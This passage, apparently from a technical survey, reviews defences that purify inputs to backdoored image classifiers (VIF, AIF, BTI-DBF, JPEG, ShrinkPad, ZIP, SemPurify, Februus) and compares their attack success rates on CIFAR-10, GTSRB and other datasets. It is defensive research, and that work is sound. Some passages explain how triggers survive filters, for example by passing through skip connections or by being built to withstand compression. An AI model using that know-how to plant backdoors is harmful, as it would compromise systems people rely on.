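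average KL = E[ ln q(z | x) − ln p(z) ]

where E is the average over pictures and noise. Subtracting ln q(z) and adding it again changes nothing, but lets us split the expression in two:

average KL = E[ ln q(z | x) − ln q(z) ] + E[ ln q(z) − ln p(z) ]

The first average compares the latent distribution for a known picture with that for an unknown one. This is the mutual information between the picture and its latent values, I(x; z), which tells us how much of the picture one can learn from z. The second average is the KL divergence between the aggregate and the standard normal distribution. So

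average KL = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

Neither part can be negative, so the mutual information cannot exceed the average KL. Reducing the average KL to 100 nats, for example, guarantees that the decoder receives at most 100 nats of information per picture on average.

Suppose a filter encodes only two pictures, equally common, with one latent variable. The variable has a mean of 1 for one picture and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Each picture then uses the 0.82 nats worked out above, which divide into two parts. The first is the mutual information. Telling the two pictures apart without error would take ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the noise occasionally makes one look like the other, so the mutual information is slightly lower, at 0.63 nats. The other 0.19 nats arise because the aggregate distribution has two humps, at 1 and −1, while the standard normal distribution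 has one.

This proves that the penalty limits how much information the decoder gets about clean pictures. It does not prove that the filter removes triggers, because the identity does not distinguish a trigger from any other content. For a given penalty per nat, training keeps the information that most reduces the loss on clean pictures, so the filter may discard a fine detail that separates two classes before it discards a trigger made of common shapes and colours.

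The limit also applies only on average over the clean pictures used in training, and the penalty is computed only during training. When the filter is in use, the encoder could produce means far from zero for a triggered picture, and the latent values would then carry more information than the limit allows.

There is still a reason to expect the method to work. Encoding a feature that never appears in clean pictures does not lower the training loss, so training does not push the filter to reserve latent variables for it. Random noise and oddly coloured patches are such features, but a faint photograph is not, nor is a slight warp, which only moves existing features. Experiments are needed to determine how far compression helps with these last two.

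### What each term achieved on CIFAR-10

The table compares the three filters that Do and colleagues tested. "Copy" is the autoencoder trained on reconstruction error alone. All the attacks have a single target class. The figures are percentages or percentage points, and lower is better.

| Attack | Attack success rate: Copy | IF | VIF | Recovery drop: Copy | IF | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
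| BadNet+ | 2.74 | 2.30 | 2.52 | 8.60 | 7.79 | 11.27 |
| noise-BI+ | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 4.97 | 4.43 | 7.10 |
| image-BI+ | 35.85 | 37.48 | 10.52 | 33.60 | 34.30 | 16.50 |
| Input-Aware | 20.48 | 16.35 | 3.07 | 22.80 | 18.96 | 12.38 |
| WaNet | 34.85 | 4.82 | 3.96 | 30.37 | 6.80 | 10.67 |

Compression helps most against image-BI+. Of the 2,700 triggered pictures that count towards the success rate, 1,012 got the attacker's label with IF and 284 with VIF. An attack that works one time in ten is still a serious threat if the attacker can try repeatedly. Input-Aware's success rate fell from 16.35 percent with IF to 3.07 percent with VIF. For the other three attacks, IF reduced the success rate nearly as much as VIF did.

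Compression also lowers accuracy. Clean accuracy fell by 3.2 to 4.8 points with IF and by 6.4 to 8.0 points with VIF, and this loss also affects the recovery of triggered pictures. VIF recovered the right label more often than IF for image-BI+ and Input-Aware, but less often for the other three attacks. A defender who knew that the trigger was a patch would do better without the compression. The case for VIF is that defenders don't know the type of trigger, and its worst result is much better, with a recovery drop of 16.50 points compared with 34.30 for IF.

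### Choosing the weight of the penalty

When λ2 is zero, the loss does not penalize information, and the filter can keep as much of the picture as its architecture allows. When λ2 is very large, the filter minimizes the loss by turning every latent variable into noise. The KL is then zero, so by the identity the mutual information is also zero, and the filter's output no longer depends on its input. Between these extremes, a larger λ2 generally lowers both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy.

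Do and colleagues trained VIF with a range of values and chose 0.003 by recovery accuracy, the share of triggered pictures that the classifier labels correctly after filtering. Recovery accuracy is a sensible measure to maximise because it is low when the trigger survives or the picture is too blurred to recognise.

Against the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10, going from IF, which has no penalty, to VIF with λ2 at 0.003 raised the clean-accuracy drop from 4.47 to 7.67 points. But it also lowered the attack's success rate by 13 points and the recovery drop from 18.96 to 12.38 points. At this setting, the filter restored the correct label to more triggered pictures than blurring caused to be misclassified.

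Do and colleagues set λ2 to 0.003 for all attacks and datasets unless they note otherwise, which makes the results more credible than if they had picked the best value each time. However, the same penalty per nat doesn't compress every dataset equally. MNIST digits are simple, and the filter can keep them recognisable with little information. In two all-target attacks on MNIST, VIF did not reduce clean accuracy, but BadNet+ still succeeded on 49.67 percent of triggered pictures and Input-Aware on 63.58 percent. Since no accuracy was lost, there was room to try a larger λ2, though it is unknown whether that would have stopped the attacks.

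### Choosing the architecture

The network's layout also affects how much of the picture gets through. Do and colleagues trained VIF on CIFAR-10 with four layouts, which they label A to D, from least to most accurate at rebuilding a clean picture.

The number of values in the middle of each plain autoencoder can be calculated from its published layers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). The other columns give the range across the five single-target attacks.

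| Layout | Numbers in the middle | Clean-accuracy drop | Attack success rate | Recovery drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 32.65 to 40.90 | 3.52 to 14.52 | 32.94 to 42.43 |
| B | 2,048 | 8.73 to 10.48 | 1.96 to 10.59 | 10.32 to 18.87 |
| C | 8,192 | 6.43 to 7.97 | 1.22 to 10.52 | 7.10 to 16.50 |
| D | 8,192, plus two skip connections | −0.10 to 0.27 | 98.85 to 100.0 | 83.33 to 84.96 |

Layout A discards far too much and gives no extra protection in return, since four of the five attacks succeed more often with A than with C. Some of these successes are probably ordinary classification mistakes. After filtering with A, the classifier gets close to half of the triggered pictures wrong. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 5 percent of the pictures would land in the target class by accident. That would account for most of the attack success rates with A,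 but not for the 14.52 percent of noise-BI+.

C has the best recovery figures for all five attacks and is the layout used for the VIF results above. Its middle layer is larger than the picture itself, which seems odd for a filter that is supposed to compress. If the variational version keeps these sizes, the size of the middle layer can't limit the information, so the limit must come largely from the noise and the KL penalty. This would explain why the penalty made such a difference to image-BI+, since without it C has more than enough room for a picture and a faint second picture on top.

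D uses the same encoder layers as C. Its decoder scales the picture back up by a different method and also receives the output of two early encoder layers through skip connections. Designers often add skip connections to preserve fine detail, but here they also preserved the trigger. One of them starts after the first block of the encoder, where the picture still has its full resolution, and joins the decoder just before the last block. The network can easily copy a picture along this route without increasing the KL penalty, which applies only to the latent variables in the middle. The network learned to do this. The classification and reconstruction losses were low, and the KL was almost zero because the middle layer carried no information.

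Do and colleagues trained D with ten values of λ2, from 0 to 1, against the Input-Aware attack. The value had no effect on the attack's success. This makes sense, because penalizing information in the middle layer more heavily does nothing if all the information bypasses that layer.

They suggest either adding noise to the skip connections and including them in the KL penalty, or shrinking the whole network with standard model-compression methods, but they tested neither repair. A defender who wants to build a filter from a ready-made image-restoration network should therefore check it for skip connections first.

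### Tuning without the attacker's triggers

Choosing λ2 or C by recovery accuracy requires triggered pictures. The researchers had some because they had built the attacks themselves, but a real defender has none and so can't measure recovery accuracy. The published results show what VIF can do with a well-chosen λ2, but not how to find one for a new classifier or a new kind of picture.

A defender can measure clean accuracy, but maximising it leads to the wrong choice of settings. Of the four layouts, D loses the least clean accuracy but gives no protection. Similarly, the value of λ2 with the best clean accuracy will usually be one that gives little or no compression.

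It makes more sense to set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy and compress up to that limit, as Do and colleagues did with network pruning. A defender could raise λ2 in steps, train a filter at each step, and keep the last one whose accuracy loss is within the limit. On MNIST, this would have led to a λ2 above 0.003. The procedure assumes that more compression gives more protection, but in layout A this is false beyond some point, so the limit should be well below the accuracy lost there. The procedure also requires several full training runs and doesn't estimate how often an attack would still succeed.

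The KL is a useful check that needs no triggers. If the filtered pictures are sharp while the KL is close to zero, the information must be bypassing the latent variables, as it does in D. Another warning sign is clean accuracy that stays the same no matter how high λ2 is set.

To learn more, the defender has to make triggers. The simple way is to apply patches, noise, faint overlaid pictures and warps to the clean pictures, then compare the filtered results with the filtered clean pictures. This shows what the filter removes, but it can't measure the attack success rate, because the defender's triggers will not normally activate the backdoor in the suspect classifier.

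To get such a rate, the defender could train a substitute classifier with a known backdoor, train filters for it with different values of λ2, and measure recovery accuracy directly. Do and colleagues in effect did this, with five attacks in place of the real one. The defender needs enough labelled pictures to train a classifier, and the chosen λ2 will suit the real attack only if the known backdoor's trigger is at least as hard to remove as the real one.

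The choice of practice triggers can affect how well the filter works. On CIFAR-10, somebody who practised on patches or random noise would have seen better recovery with IF than with VIF, and so would have dropped the penalty. The image-BI+ attack would then have succeeded 37 percent of the time instead of 11 percent. Practising on several kinds of trigger and choosing λ2 by its worst result across them is safer. Very large triggers are an exception, because they destroy so much of the image that no value of λ2 can recover it.

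Writing triggers by hand also limits the test to patterns the defender has thought of. The generator that Do and colleagues train alongside AIF could supply a wider range of triggers. A defender could hold out some of these to choose λ2, but a filter trained against a generator will perform better on that generator's triggers than on an attacker's.

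## Training a filter against generated triggers

VIF trains only on clean pictures, so it discards detail whether or not that detail could activate a backdoor. Do and colleagues argue that a filter could be more selective if its training also used what the suspect classifier has learned. Their second filter, Adversarial Input Filtering (AIF), does this with a generator, a network that makes artificial triggers by searching for patterns the classifier responds to. AIF trains on pictures containing these triggers and learns to restore the clean originals.

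The two networks train against each other. The generator's loss is low when a trigger still works after filtering, and the filter's loss is low when the trigger fails. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The term does not mean that AIF cleans adversarial examples, although the generator probably finds some patterns of that kind.

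### The generator's loss

The generator takes 128 random numbers and a class k, which is random during training because the defender doesn't know the attacker's target. It returns a mask m and a pattern p, and the usual blending formula combines them with a clean image x to give the triggered image x'.

Different random numbers can give different triggers for the same class. But the generator never receives the picture, so it cannot fit a trigger to each picture as the Input-Aware attack does.

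Its loss is

−log p(k | x') + λ0 · max(‖m‖ − δ, 0) − λ3 · log p(k | F(x'))

The first term is small when the classifier labels the unfiltered triggered picture k. The second penalises a mask whose size, or norm, exceeds a limit δ. Together, these two terms define much the same search as the one in Neural Cleanse. The third term is small when the classifier still labels the picture k after filtering. Do and colleagues set δ to 0.05, λ0 to 0.01 and λ3 to 0.3.

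Suppose the mask is within the limit, and the classifier gives class k a probability of 0.9 before filtering and 0.2 after it. The loss is then 0.105 + 0.3 × 1.609 = 0.588. If the trigger passed through the filter unchanged, the second probability would also be 0.9 and the loss would be 0.137. This difference in loss pushes the generator towards triggers that the filter misses.

### The filter's loss

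The filter minimises

−log p(y | F(x)) + λ1 · ‖F(x) − x‖ − λ4 · log p(y | F(x')) + λ5 · ‖F(x') − x‖

where y is the true label. The first two terms are the IF loss on the clean picture. The other two ask the same of the triggered picture, which should get the label y after filtering and look like x. The last term compares the output with the clean original x, because comparing it with x' would teach the filter to preserve the trigger.

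AIF uses weights of 0.1 for λ1, 0.3 for λ4 and 0.01 for λ5. VIF uses a λ1 of 1.0, so AIF puts much less weight on copying the clean picture exactly.

The filter in AIF is an autoencoder without the KL penalty. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, it uses layout C from the previous section. This layout has enough capacity to copy a trigger, so only the training discourages copying.

### The order of training

Do and colleagues first train each network separately for 100 epochs, or passes over the clean pictures. The generator minimises the first two terms of its loss, which do not involve the filter, and the filter minimises the IF loss, which does not involve triggers. They do this so that both networks are in a good state before being trained against each other. An untrained generator would give the filter only harmless patterns to train on, and an untrained filter would spoil every picture, so the generator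 would learn little about which triggers survive filtering.

After that, the two networks take turns:

1. Take a batch of clean pictures with their labels, and draw random numbers and classes for the generator.
2. Blend the generator's triggers into the pictures.
3. Run the triggered pictures through the classifier, both directly and after filtering, and adjust the generator.
4. Run the clean and the triggered pictures through the filter and the classifier, and adjust the filter.

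The classifier does not change during training. The generator's learning rate is 0.0003, and the filter's is 0.001. The defender can discard the generator after training, so AIF adds no more computation at run time than IF with the same layout.

Much of the generator's work is wasted when the attack has a single target class. Only one draw in ten is the real target on CIFAR-10, and one in 43 on GTSRB. The other classes have no backdoor to find, but the defender can't tell which ones to skip.

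### Why the triggers grow

As the filter improves, the generator can respond by finding a pattern that the filter misses or by making the trigger bigger. Making the trigger bigger is easier. A big enough trigger hides the picture underneath, and then no filter can recover the label.

The penalty on the norm is too weak to prevent this. A mask with a norm of 0.20 is 0.15 over the limit, which adds 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015 to the loss. Raising the probability of class k after filtering from 0.20 to 0.21 lowers the loss by about 0.015, ten times as much.

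In training runs on GTSRB, Do and colleagues saw the average norm rise despite the penalty. The filter became worse at restoring the triggered images and their labels, and at reconstructing clean images.

Their remedy is to cap the mask's norm at δ. If the norm exceeds δ, they multiply the whole mask by δ / ‖m‖. With a norm of 0.20 and a cap of 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so a mask value of 0.4 becomes 0.1. If the generator doubled every value in this mask, the norm would be 0.40 and the factor 0.125, so the 0.8 would again become 0.1. Once the norm reaches the cap, scaling up the mask has no effect, and the generator can improve only by changing the mask's shape or the pattern.

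This rule has a sharp corner at the cap, which can make training by gradients less smooth. Do and colleagues also derive a rounded version, in which the factor is

1 − τ · ln(1 + exp((‖m‖ − δ) / τ)) / (‖m‖ + Ω)

Here τ is 0.01 and controls the rounding, and Ω is a small constant, about 0.00007, that keeps the factor from becoming negative. For a norm of 0.20, the factor is still 0.25. For a norm of 0.05, it is 0.86, compared with 1 under the first rule. The two versions performed about equally well.

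Anyone copying the cap of 0.05 should check how their code computes the norm. Do and colleagues call it an L2 norm, which normally means the square root of the sum of the squared values. By that definition, a mask of 0.1 over a whole CIFAR-10 picture has a norm of about 5.5, and a cap of 0.05 would allow almost no trigger. The cap makes more sense if the norm is an average over the mask. A uniform mask of 0.1 then has a norm of 0.1, twice the cap, so the generator could not make a whole-picture blend as strong as those in noise-BI+ and image-BI+.

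### What the cap costs

The table compares AIF with and without the cap. The figures are percentages or percentage points, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Attack | Attack success rate: cap | No cap | Recovery drop: cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNet+ | 2.37 | 2.15 | 9.03 | 10.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | noise-BI+ | 1.14 | 0.78 | 6.02 | 7.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | image-BI+ | 1.96 | 1.56 | 7.10 | 7.53 |
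| CIFAR-10 | Input-Aware | 5.30 | 2.56 | 11.87 | 9.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 1.22 | 2.22 | 5.67 | 8.10 |
| GTSRB | BadNet+ | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.87 | 3.18 |
| GTSRB | noise-BI+ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 1.26 |
| GTSRB | image-BI+ | 7.47 | 0.92 | 9.54 | 5.44 |
| GTSRB | Input-Aware | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.37 | 2.60 |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The largest difference is for image-BI+ on GTSRB, where removing the cap lowers the success rate from 7.47 to 0.92 percent. The drop in clean accuracy grows from 0.13 to 0.45 points, or about 12 more errors on 3,804 clean test pictures. If the norm is an average, the lower success rate may be partly explained by the fact that only the uncapped generator can make blends as strong as the attacker's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the cap made hardly any difference to image-BI+ on CIFAR-10.

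Do and colleagues use the cap by default because it usually gives better recovery, as it does in eight of the ten cases here. It also keeps clean accuracy higher in all ten, by up to 1.5 points. But a defender who doesn't know the attack and wants to limit the worst outcome may prefer no cap, because removing it reduces the worst recovery drop from 11.87 to 10.00 points on CIFAR-10 and from 9.54 to 5.44 on GTSRB. A cap of 0.10, for example, might combine most of both advantages, but Do and colleagues report results only for 0.05 and for no cap.

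### AIF compared with VIF

These are the attack success rates, in percent, after filtering with VIF and AIF, with the cap in place. All the attacks have a single target.

| Attack | MNIST: VIF | AIF | CIFAR-10: VIF | AIF | GTSRB: VIF | AIF | CelebA: VIF | AIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet+ | 2.36 | 3.80 | 2.52 | 2.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.28 | 7.85 |
| noise-BI+ | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.51 | 12.56 |
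| image-BI+ | 0.11 | 0.11 | 10.52 | 1.96 | 12.12 | 7.47 | 14.32 | 18.40 |
| Input-Aware | 1.25 | 1.14 | 3.07 | 5.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 11.55 | 10.43 |
| WaNet | 0.48 | 0.15 | 3.96 | 1.22 | 3.67 | 0.50 | 8.30 | 12.82 |

Many of these differences are too small to matter. On CIFAR-10, the two rates for BadNet+ are 68 and 64 pictures out of 2,700.

AIF's clearest gain is for image-BI+ on CIFAR-10. It is trained on patterns that change this classifier's output, and some of them may resemble the faint photographs that compression tends to keep.

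AIF does worse than VIF against Input-Aware on CIFAR-10, with 143 pictures still getting the attacker's label instead of 83. The cap explains the difference better than the generator's inability to fit a trigger to a picture, because the uncapped version has the same limitation and yet the attack succeeds against it only 2.56 percent of the time, less often than against VIF. AIF recovers the correct label about as often as VIF here, with a recovery drop of 11.87 points against 12.38. VIF makes fewer errors in favour of the target class but more errors of other kinds.

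Do and colleagues attribute AIF's advantage to the fact that it discards only potentially malicious information, while VIF discards all noisy information. This fits the results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, where AIF has a lower recovery drop than VIF for all five attacks. On CelebA, though, VIF has the lower drop for all five. CelebA's eight classes depend on whether a person smiles, has an open mouth or wears heavy makeup. A generator trained to make small changes that alter the label could produce patterns resembling a smile or lipstick, and a filter that learned to remove them would also remove real evidence of the class. Do and colleagues didn't investigate this possibility.

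VIF is simpler to train because it doesn't need a second network or a balance between two losses. AIF is the better choice on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but given the CelebA results, it may be worth trying both when the classes differ only in small details.

### How blended triggers could help against a warp

AIF works well against WaNet on three of the four datasets, although its generator never warps a picture. Do and colleagues chose blending because they consider it the most general way to insert a trigger, as it can output any image. This is true if the mask can be 1 everywhere and the pattern can depend on the picture, but AIF's generator doesn't take the picture as input, and the cap keeps the mask small.

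A blend changes each pixel by m · (p − x), which depends only on the mask m, the pattern p and the pixel's own value x. A warp moves content within the picture, so the change also depends on neighbouring pixels. No single mask and pattern can reproduce a warp's effect on every picture.

Most of the protection against WaNet comes from the classifier's loss, which IF already has and which does not need the generator. AIF lowered the attack's success rate by only 3.6 points more than IF on CIFAR-10, 9.3 on GTSRB and 2.4 on CelebA.

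Do and colleagues offer only a general explanation for this smaller reduction, that training on synthetic triggers exposes the filter to information in the classifier about its backdoor. The generator seems unlikely to discover the warp itself. In *BAN* (2024), Xu, Liu and colleagues ran several trigger searches on 20 classifiers with a WaNet backdoor. Neural Cleanse, whose search resembles the generator's, flagged 11 of them. In the same tests, *UNICORN* (2023), which also searches for a trigger for every label but isn't restricted to masks and patterns on pixels, flagged all 20, along with 6 of 20 clean classifiers.

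The reduction from IF to AIF might instead come from the lower λ1. AIF gives exact copying a tenth of the weight it has in VIF, so the classification loss, which helped most against warps, counts for more. Or the practice triggers may teach the filter to produce images that the classifier labels correctly despite many kinds of disturbance. Two filters that Do and colleagues don't report would help separate these explanations: one trained with the lower λ1 and no triggers, and one trained on random blends instead of the generator's.

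### Reconstructing the trigger before training the filter

*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BTI-DBF, a later method whose generator does take the picture as input. The method reconstructs the trigger, which is called inversion, and then trains a filter to undo it. It has three steps.

**Separating the features.** The convolutional layers of the classifier turn a picture into a set of numbers, its features, and the final layers turn these into a label. BTI-DBF gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

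(classification loss using features · m) − (classification loss using features · (1 − m))

Here m is the set of weights. The features with high weights should be enough to predict the right label. Those with low weights should lead to a wrong label, and the method treats them as part of the backdoor.

To reconstruct the trigger, a generator takes a clean image and returns an altered copy. It is trained to keep the benign features of the two images similar and make their backdoor features different, with a limit on how much the copy can differ from the original.

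A second network, the filter, learns to turn the altered copy back into the original and to leave clean pictures unchanged. For both kinds of picture, its loss is the sum of the classification loss, the distance between the output's features and the original's, and the distance between their pixels.

This generator can adapt its changes to each picture and does not require guessing the target class. Xu, Huang and colleagues report that the reconstruction took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, using 5 percent of the training set (2,500 clean pictures).

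Training the purifier against a finished generator did not work well enough. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets patch still succeeded on 16.27 percent of triggered pictures and Input-Aware on 21.18 percent. When Xu, Huang and colleagues updated the generator and the purifier in turn, the rates fell to 1.23 percent for BadNets and below 4 percent for Input-Aware. The alternating updates are close to AIF's contest, so the result is good evidence that continuing to train the generator matters.

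The purifier is a U-Net, an image network with skip connections. In the previous section, skip connections made VIF useless because they carried the trigger around the compression. They need not ruin the defence here, because the purifier's loss penalises copying the generated triggers. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison. It tested one stripped-down version of its own defence, a U-Net trained only on clean pictures, on CIFAR-10. A BadNets patch still worked on 71 percent of triggered pictures, and WaNet on nearly all of them. In its test of the BTI-DBF purifier, the rates were 5.60 percent for BadNets and 4.37 percent for WaNet.

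### When the reconstruction is wrong

The same test found serious failures. The table compares its results with those of the method's inventors, giving attack success rates in percent after purification. Both groups also used a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 100 classes in the 2024 test and 50 in the 2025 test.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: 2024 test | 2025 test | ImageNet subset: 2024 test | 2025 test |
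|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a patch) | 1.23 | 5.60 | 7.90 | 6.17 |
| Blended (a faint whole-picture trigger) | 1.00 | 61.52 | 1.41 | 97.67 |
| WaNet (a warp) | 1.60 | 4.37 | 0.14 | 92.17 |
| BATT (a rotation) | – | 4.80 | – | 6.94 |
| Label-consistent | 1.11 | 88.92 | – | 73.81 |
| Adaptive-Patch | – | 45.99 | – | 93.35 |

The label-consistent attack adds its trigger only to training pictures that already belong to the target class, so no label looks wrong. Adaptive-Patch makes the features of triggered pictures resemble those of clean ones. The purifier stopped a plain patch in both tests, but in 2025 it failed against blends and a patch designed to evade defences.

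The 2025 figures come from a paper that proposes a competing defence, which is a reason for caution. However, three of its authors also worked on BTI-DBF, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the poor results.

Chen, Shao and colleagues attribute the failures to poor reconstruction. In their example pictures, the reconstructed trigger matches the real patch for BadNets but looks quite different from the real trigger for Blended. A purifier trained on the wrong trigger may damage useful parts of the picture and leave the real trigger in place. They add that the search can settle on a "pseudo-trigger", a natural weakness of the network unrelated to the backdoor.

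Xu, Liu and colleagues had already found a fault in the first step. Its loss falls when the weights m keep more features, because that helps predict the correct label and leaves fewer features for the second term. The formula doesn't limit this, so almost all the weights can end up at 1, leaving almost nothing to represent the backdoor. For a Blended classifier with 8,192 features, the weights added up to 8,118. The original method flagged none of 20 Blended classifiers as backdoored, but it flagged all 20 after Xu, Liu and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the weights.

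This fault does not fully explain the purifier's results. The weights for a BadNets classifier added up to 8,054, nearly as high a total, yet the purifier stopped BadNets in both tests. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested the penalty as an aid to detection and did not train a purifier with it, so it is unclear how much the penalty would help a purifier.

AIF may be less vulnerable to a wrong reconstruction, because its generator keeps producing triggers for every class from new random numbers, so the filter never depends on a single trigger. But all the AIF results above come from its designers, and the BTI-DBF purifier also looked reliable when its designers tested it.

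## Filtering with standard codecs, pretrained image models and local repair

A customer who can only send pictures to a remote classifier can't train VIF, AIF or the BTI-DBF purifier. They can instead filter the pictures with a fixed operation, such as JPEG compression, or with a large image model pretrained on general photographs.

A fixed operation takes little compute but damages the picture along with the trigger. Later methods try to limit the damage by regenerating lost detail or by changing only the part of the picture that looks suspicious.

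### JPEG compression

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger for fine patterns because people hardly notice those patterns. In the usual table for brightness at quality 50, the step is 16 for the flat tone and 99 for the finest pattern.

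Suppose a faint trigger adds 35 to the strength of the finest pattern, in a block where the picture itself has none of that pattern. Since 35 / 99 = 0.35 rounds to 0, compression removes the addition. If the trigger adds 35 to the flat tone instead, 35 / 16 = 2.19 rounds to 2 and comes back as 32 after decompression, so almost all of it survives.

Many nearly invisible triggers consist largely of fine detail that people overlook and JPEG compression discards. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) removed the high-frequency components from test images containing triggers and found that invisible attacks then succeeded much less often. However, an attacker who expects compression can design a trigger that survives it.

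Compression should do less against a patch several pixels wide, which loses its sharp edges but keeps its colour. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, tested such a patch, a coloured square, on object detectors, which locate and label every object in a picture. They built backdoored detectors of two architectures. In one version of the attack, the detector mislabels an object carrying the square. In the other, it does not report the object.

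They then compressed the test pictures at several JPEG quality settings. No setting greatly reduced either attack without also causing a large loss of detection quality on ordinary pictures. The best setting against the relabelling attack was a quality of 25. The attack still succeeded on more than 60 percent of triggered objects, and the detector reported the true class for fewer than 45 percent. (The two groups can overlap, because a detector can report one object under two labels.)

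This was a hard test for JPEG compression because the attacker controls the training and aims for a trigger that works at any position and size. JPEG may still stop a faint trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't rely on that.

### Shrinking and padding

ShrinkPad shrinks the image slightly, then adds a black border to restore the original size. This also shrinks and moves the trigger, so it may no longer match what the classifier learned.

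*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested ShrinkPad and five other purifiers, including its own, on classifiers with five kinds of backdoor. These were BadNets, WaNet, Blended with random noise, PhysicalBA (which, like BadNets, uses a small patch) and Semantic Blended (which mixes in a faint cartoon). The purifiers could not use the classifier's internals or clean pictures from the task, which excluded REFINE because its U-Net needs clean training pictures.

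On CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad cut the success rate of the BadNets patch to 2.85 percent, but clean accuracy fell from 88 to 58 percent because the classifier had not learned to label shrunken pictures. The PhysicalBA attack applies transformations during training so that the trigger will work under real-world conditions. This apparently taught its classifier to recognise both the objects and the trigger after resizing. With ShrinkPad, the classifier kept a clean accuracy of 91 percent, but the trigger still worked on 91 percent of pictures.

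On GTSRB, the PhysicalBA classifier lacked this tolerance. ShrinkPad reduced the attack's success to 3 percent, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 98 to 44 percent. A defender who finds that ShrinkPad barely lowers clean accuracy should therefore suspect that the trigger still works too.

### Regenerating the whole picture

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. During training, it receives pictures of the form

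x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where x is a real picture, ε is random noise, and a sets the mixture. With a near 1 the picture is almost clean, and with a near 0 it is almost pure noise. The network learns to estimate ε. To generate a picture, it starts from noise and removes a little at a time, filling in detail typical of its training photographs. A purifier relies on the trigger not being typical.

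ZIP, from 2023, first blurs the picture to destroy the trigger. A pretrained diffusion model then generates the missing detail, using the blurred picture as a guide. Without this guide, the model could produce a convincing picture of something else.

The guide can also preserve part of the trigger. Suppose the defender averages each block of four pixels and requires the new picture to have the same averages. If all four pixels in a block have a value of 0.8 and a trigger sets one of them to 0, the average drops to 0.6. The model could fill the block with four values of 0.6, which would remove the dark dot but leave the block darker than it was. If the trigger sets all four pixels to 0, the average is 0 and the constraint preserves the trigger completely. A stronger blur would deal with larger triggers but leave the model less information about what the picture showed.

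The results in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) fit this explanation. With ZIP in place, a 3×3-pixel BadNets patch succeeded on 5.56 percent of CIFAR-10 images, and a 7×7-pixel patch succeeded on 39.12 percent.

In the test by Yu and colleagues, ZIP cut average attack success to between 3 and 7 percent, depending on the dataset. Clean accuracy fell by about 14 points on CIFAR-10, 17 on GTSRB and 5 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, the WaNet classifier lost the most accuracy, dropping from 88 to 59 percent. Slightly displaced edges may be the cause, as with the copying autoencoder on GTSRB.

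DataElixir also uses a diffusion model, but it changes only the pictures that appear to contain a trigger, based on their predicted labels. Clean accuracy therefore stayed within about 3 points of the undefended classifiers on average. When DataElixir misses a trigger, however, the classifier receives it intact. On Imagenette, the Blended attack still succeeded on 96.66 percent of pictures.

Even when DataElixir detected a trigger, the classifier did not always give the right label. On GTSRB, the BadNets patch succeeded 2.49 percent of the time after DataElixir, but the classifier labelled only 41.73 percent of the triggered signs correctly. DataElixir can also clean a training set before a defender trains a new model, but Yu and colleagues tested it only on incoming pictures.

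### Adding a description of the picture

SemPurify, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, gives the generator more information about what the blurred picture should contain. It has three steps:

1. An image-tagging model, RAM, takes the incoming picture and returns a list of tags, such as "church" and "tower", along with a more detailed numerical description called an embedding.
2. A blur or similar operation damages the trigger.
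3. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates a new picture guided by the blurred picture, the tags and the embedding.

Yu and colleagues used an existing restoration model for the third step and did not train it further on their test datasets.

The tags and the embedding come from the unblurred picture, so the method works only if the trigger doesn't mislead the tagger. It probably won't, because the attacker put the backdoor in the classifier, not the tagger. In one example, a patch made the classifier label a church as a dog, but the patch added only "daylight" and "lead to" to the tagger's output. The defender must also trust the tagger and the generator, since either could have its own backdoor.

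A test on Imagenette with the faint cartoon measured the two kinds of guidance separately and together. With tags alone, the attack succeeded on only 0.31 percent of pictures, but clean accuracy was 56.78 percent because a few words constrain the generator too little. With the embedding alone, clean accuracy was 73.42 percent and the attack succeeded on 6.96 percent of pictures, presumably because a description detailed enough to preserve the object also preserves some of the cartoon. With both, clean accuracy was 79.36 percent and the attack succeeded on 6.11 percent.

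The tags did not help against the BadNets patch, where the embedding alone did equally well. In the same test, recovery accuracy against WaNet fell from 82.70 to 76.91 percent when tags were added to the embedding. But the full method's accuracy against WaNet is 82.34 percent in the main results, so the effect of the tags on this attack is unclear.

### Finding and replacing a suspicious region

If the trigger is a patch, a filter can repair just that part of the picture instead of regenerating all of it. Februus looks for the patch with Grad-CAM, which uses the classifier's gradients to compute a heatmap of the areas that contributed most to its answer. An active trigger should be the hottest area, so Februus deletes that area and inpaints the hole, filling it to match its surroundings. Because Februus needs gradients, it does not suit a customer who can only send pictures to a service.

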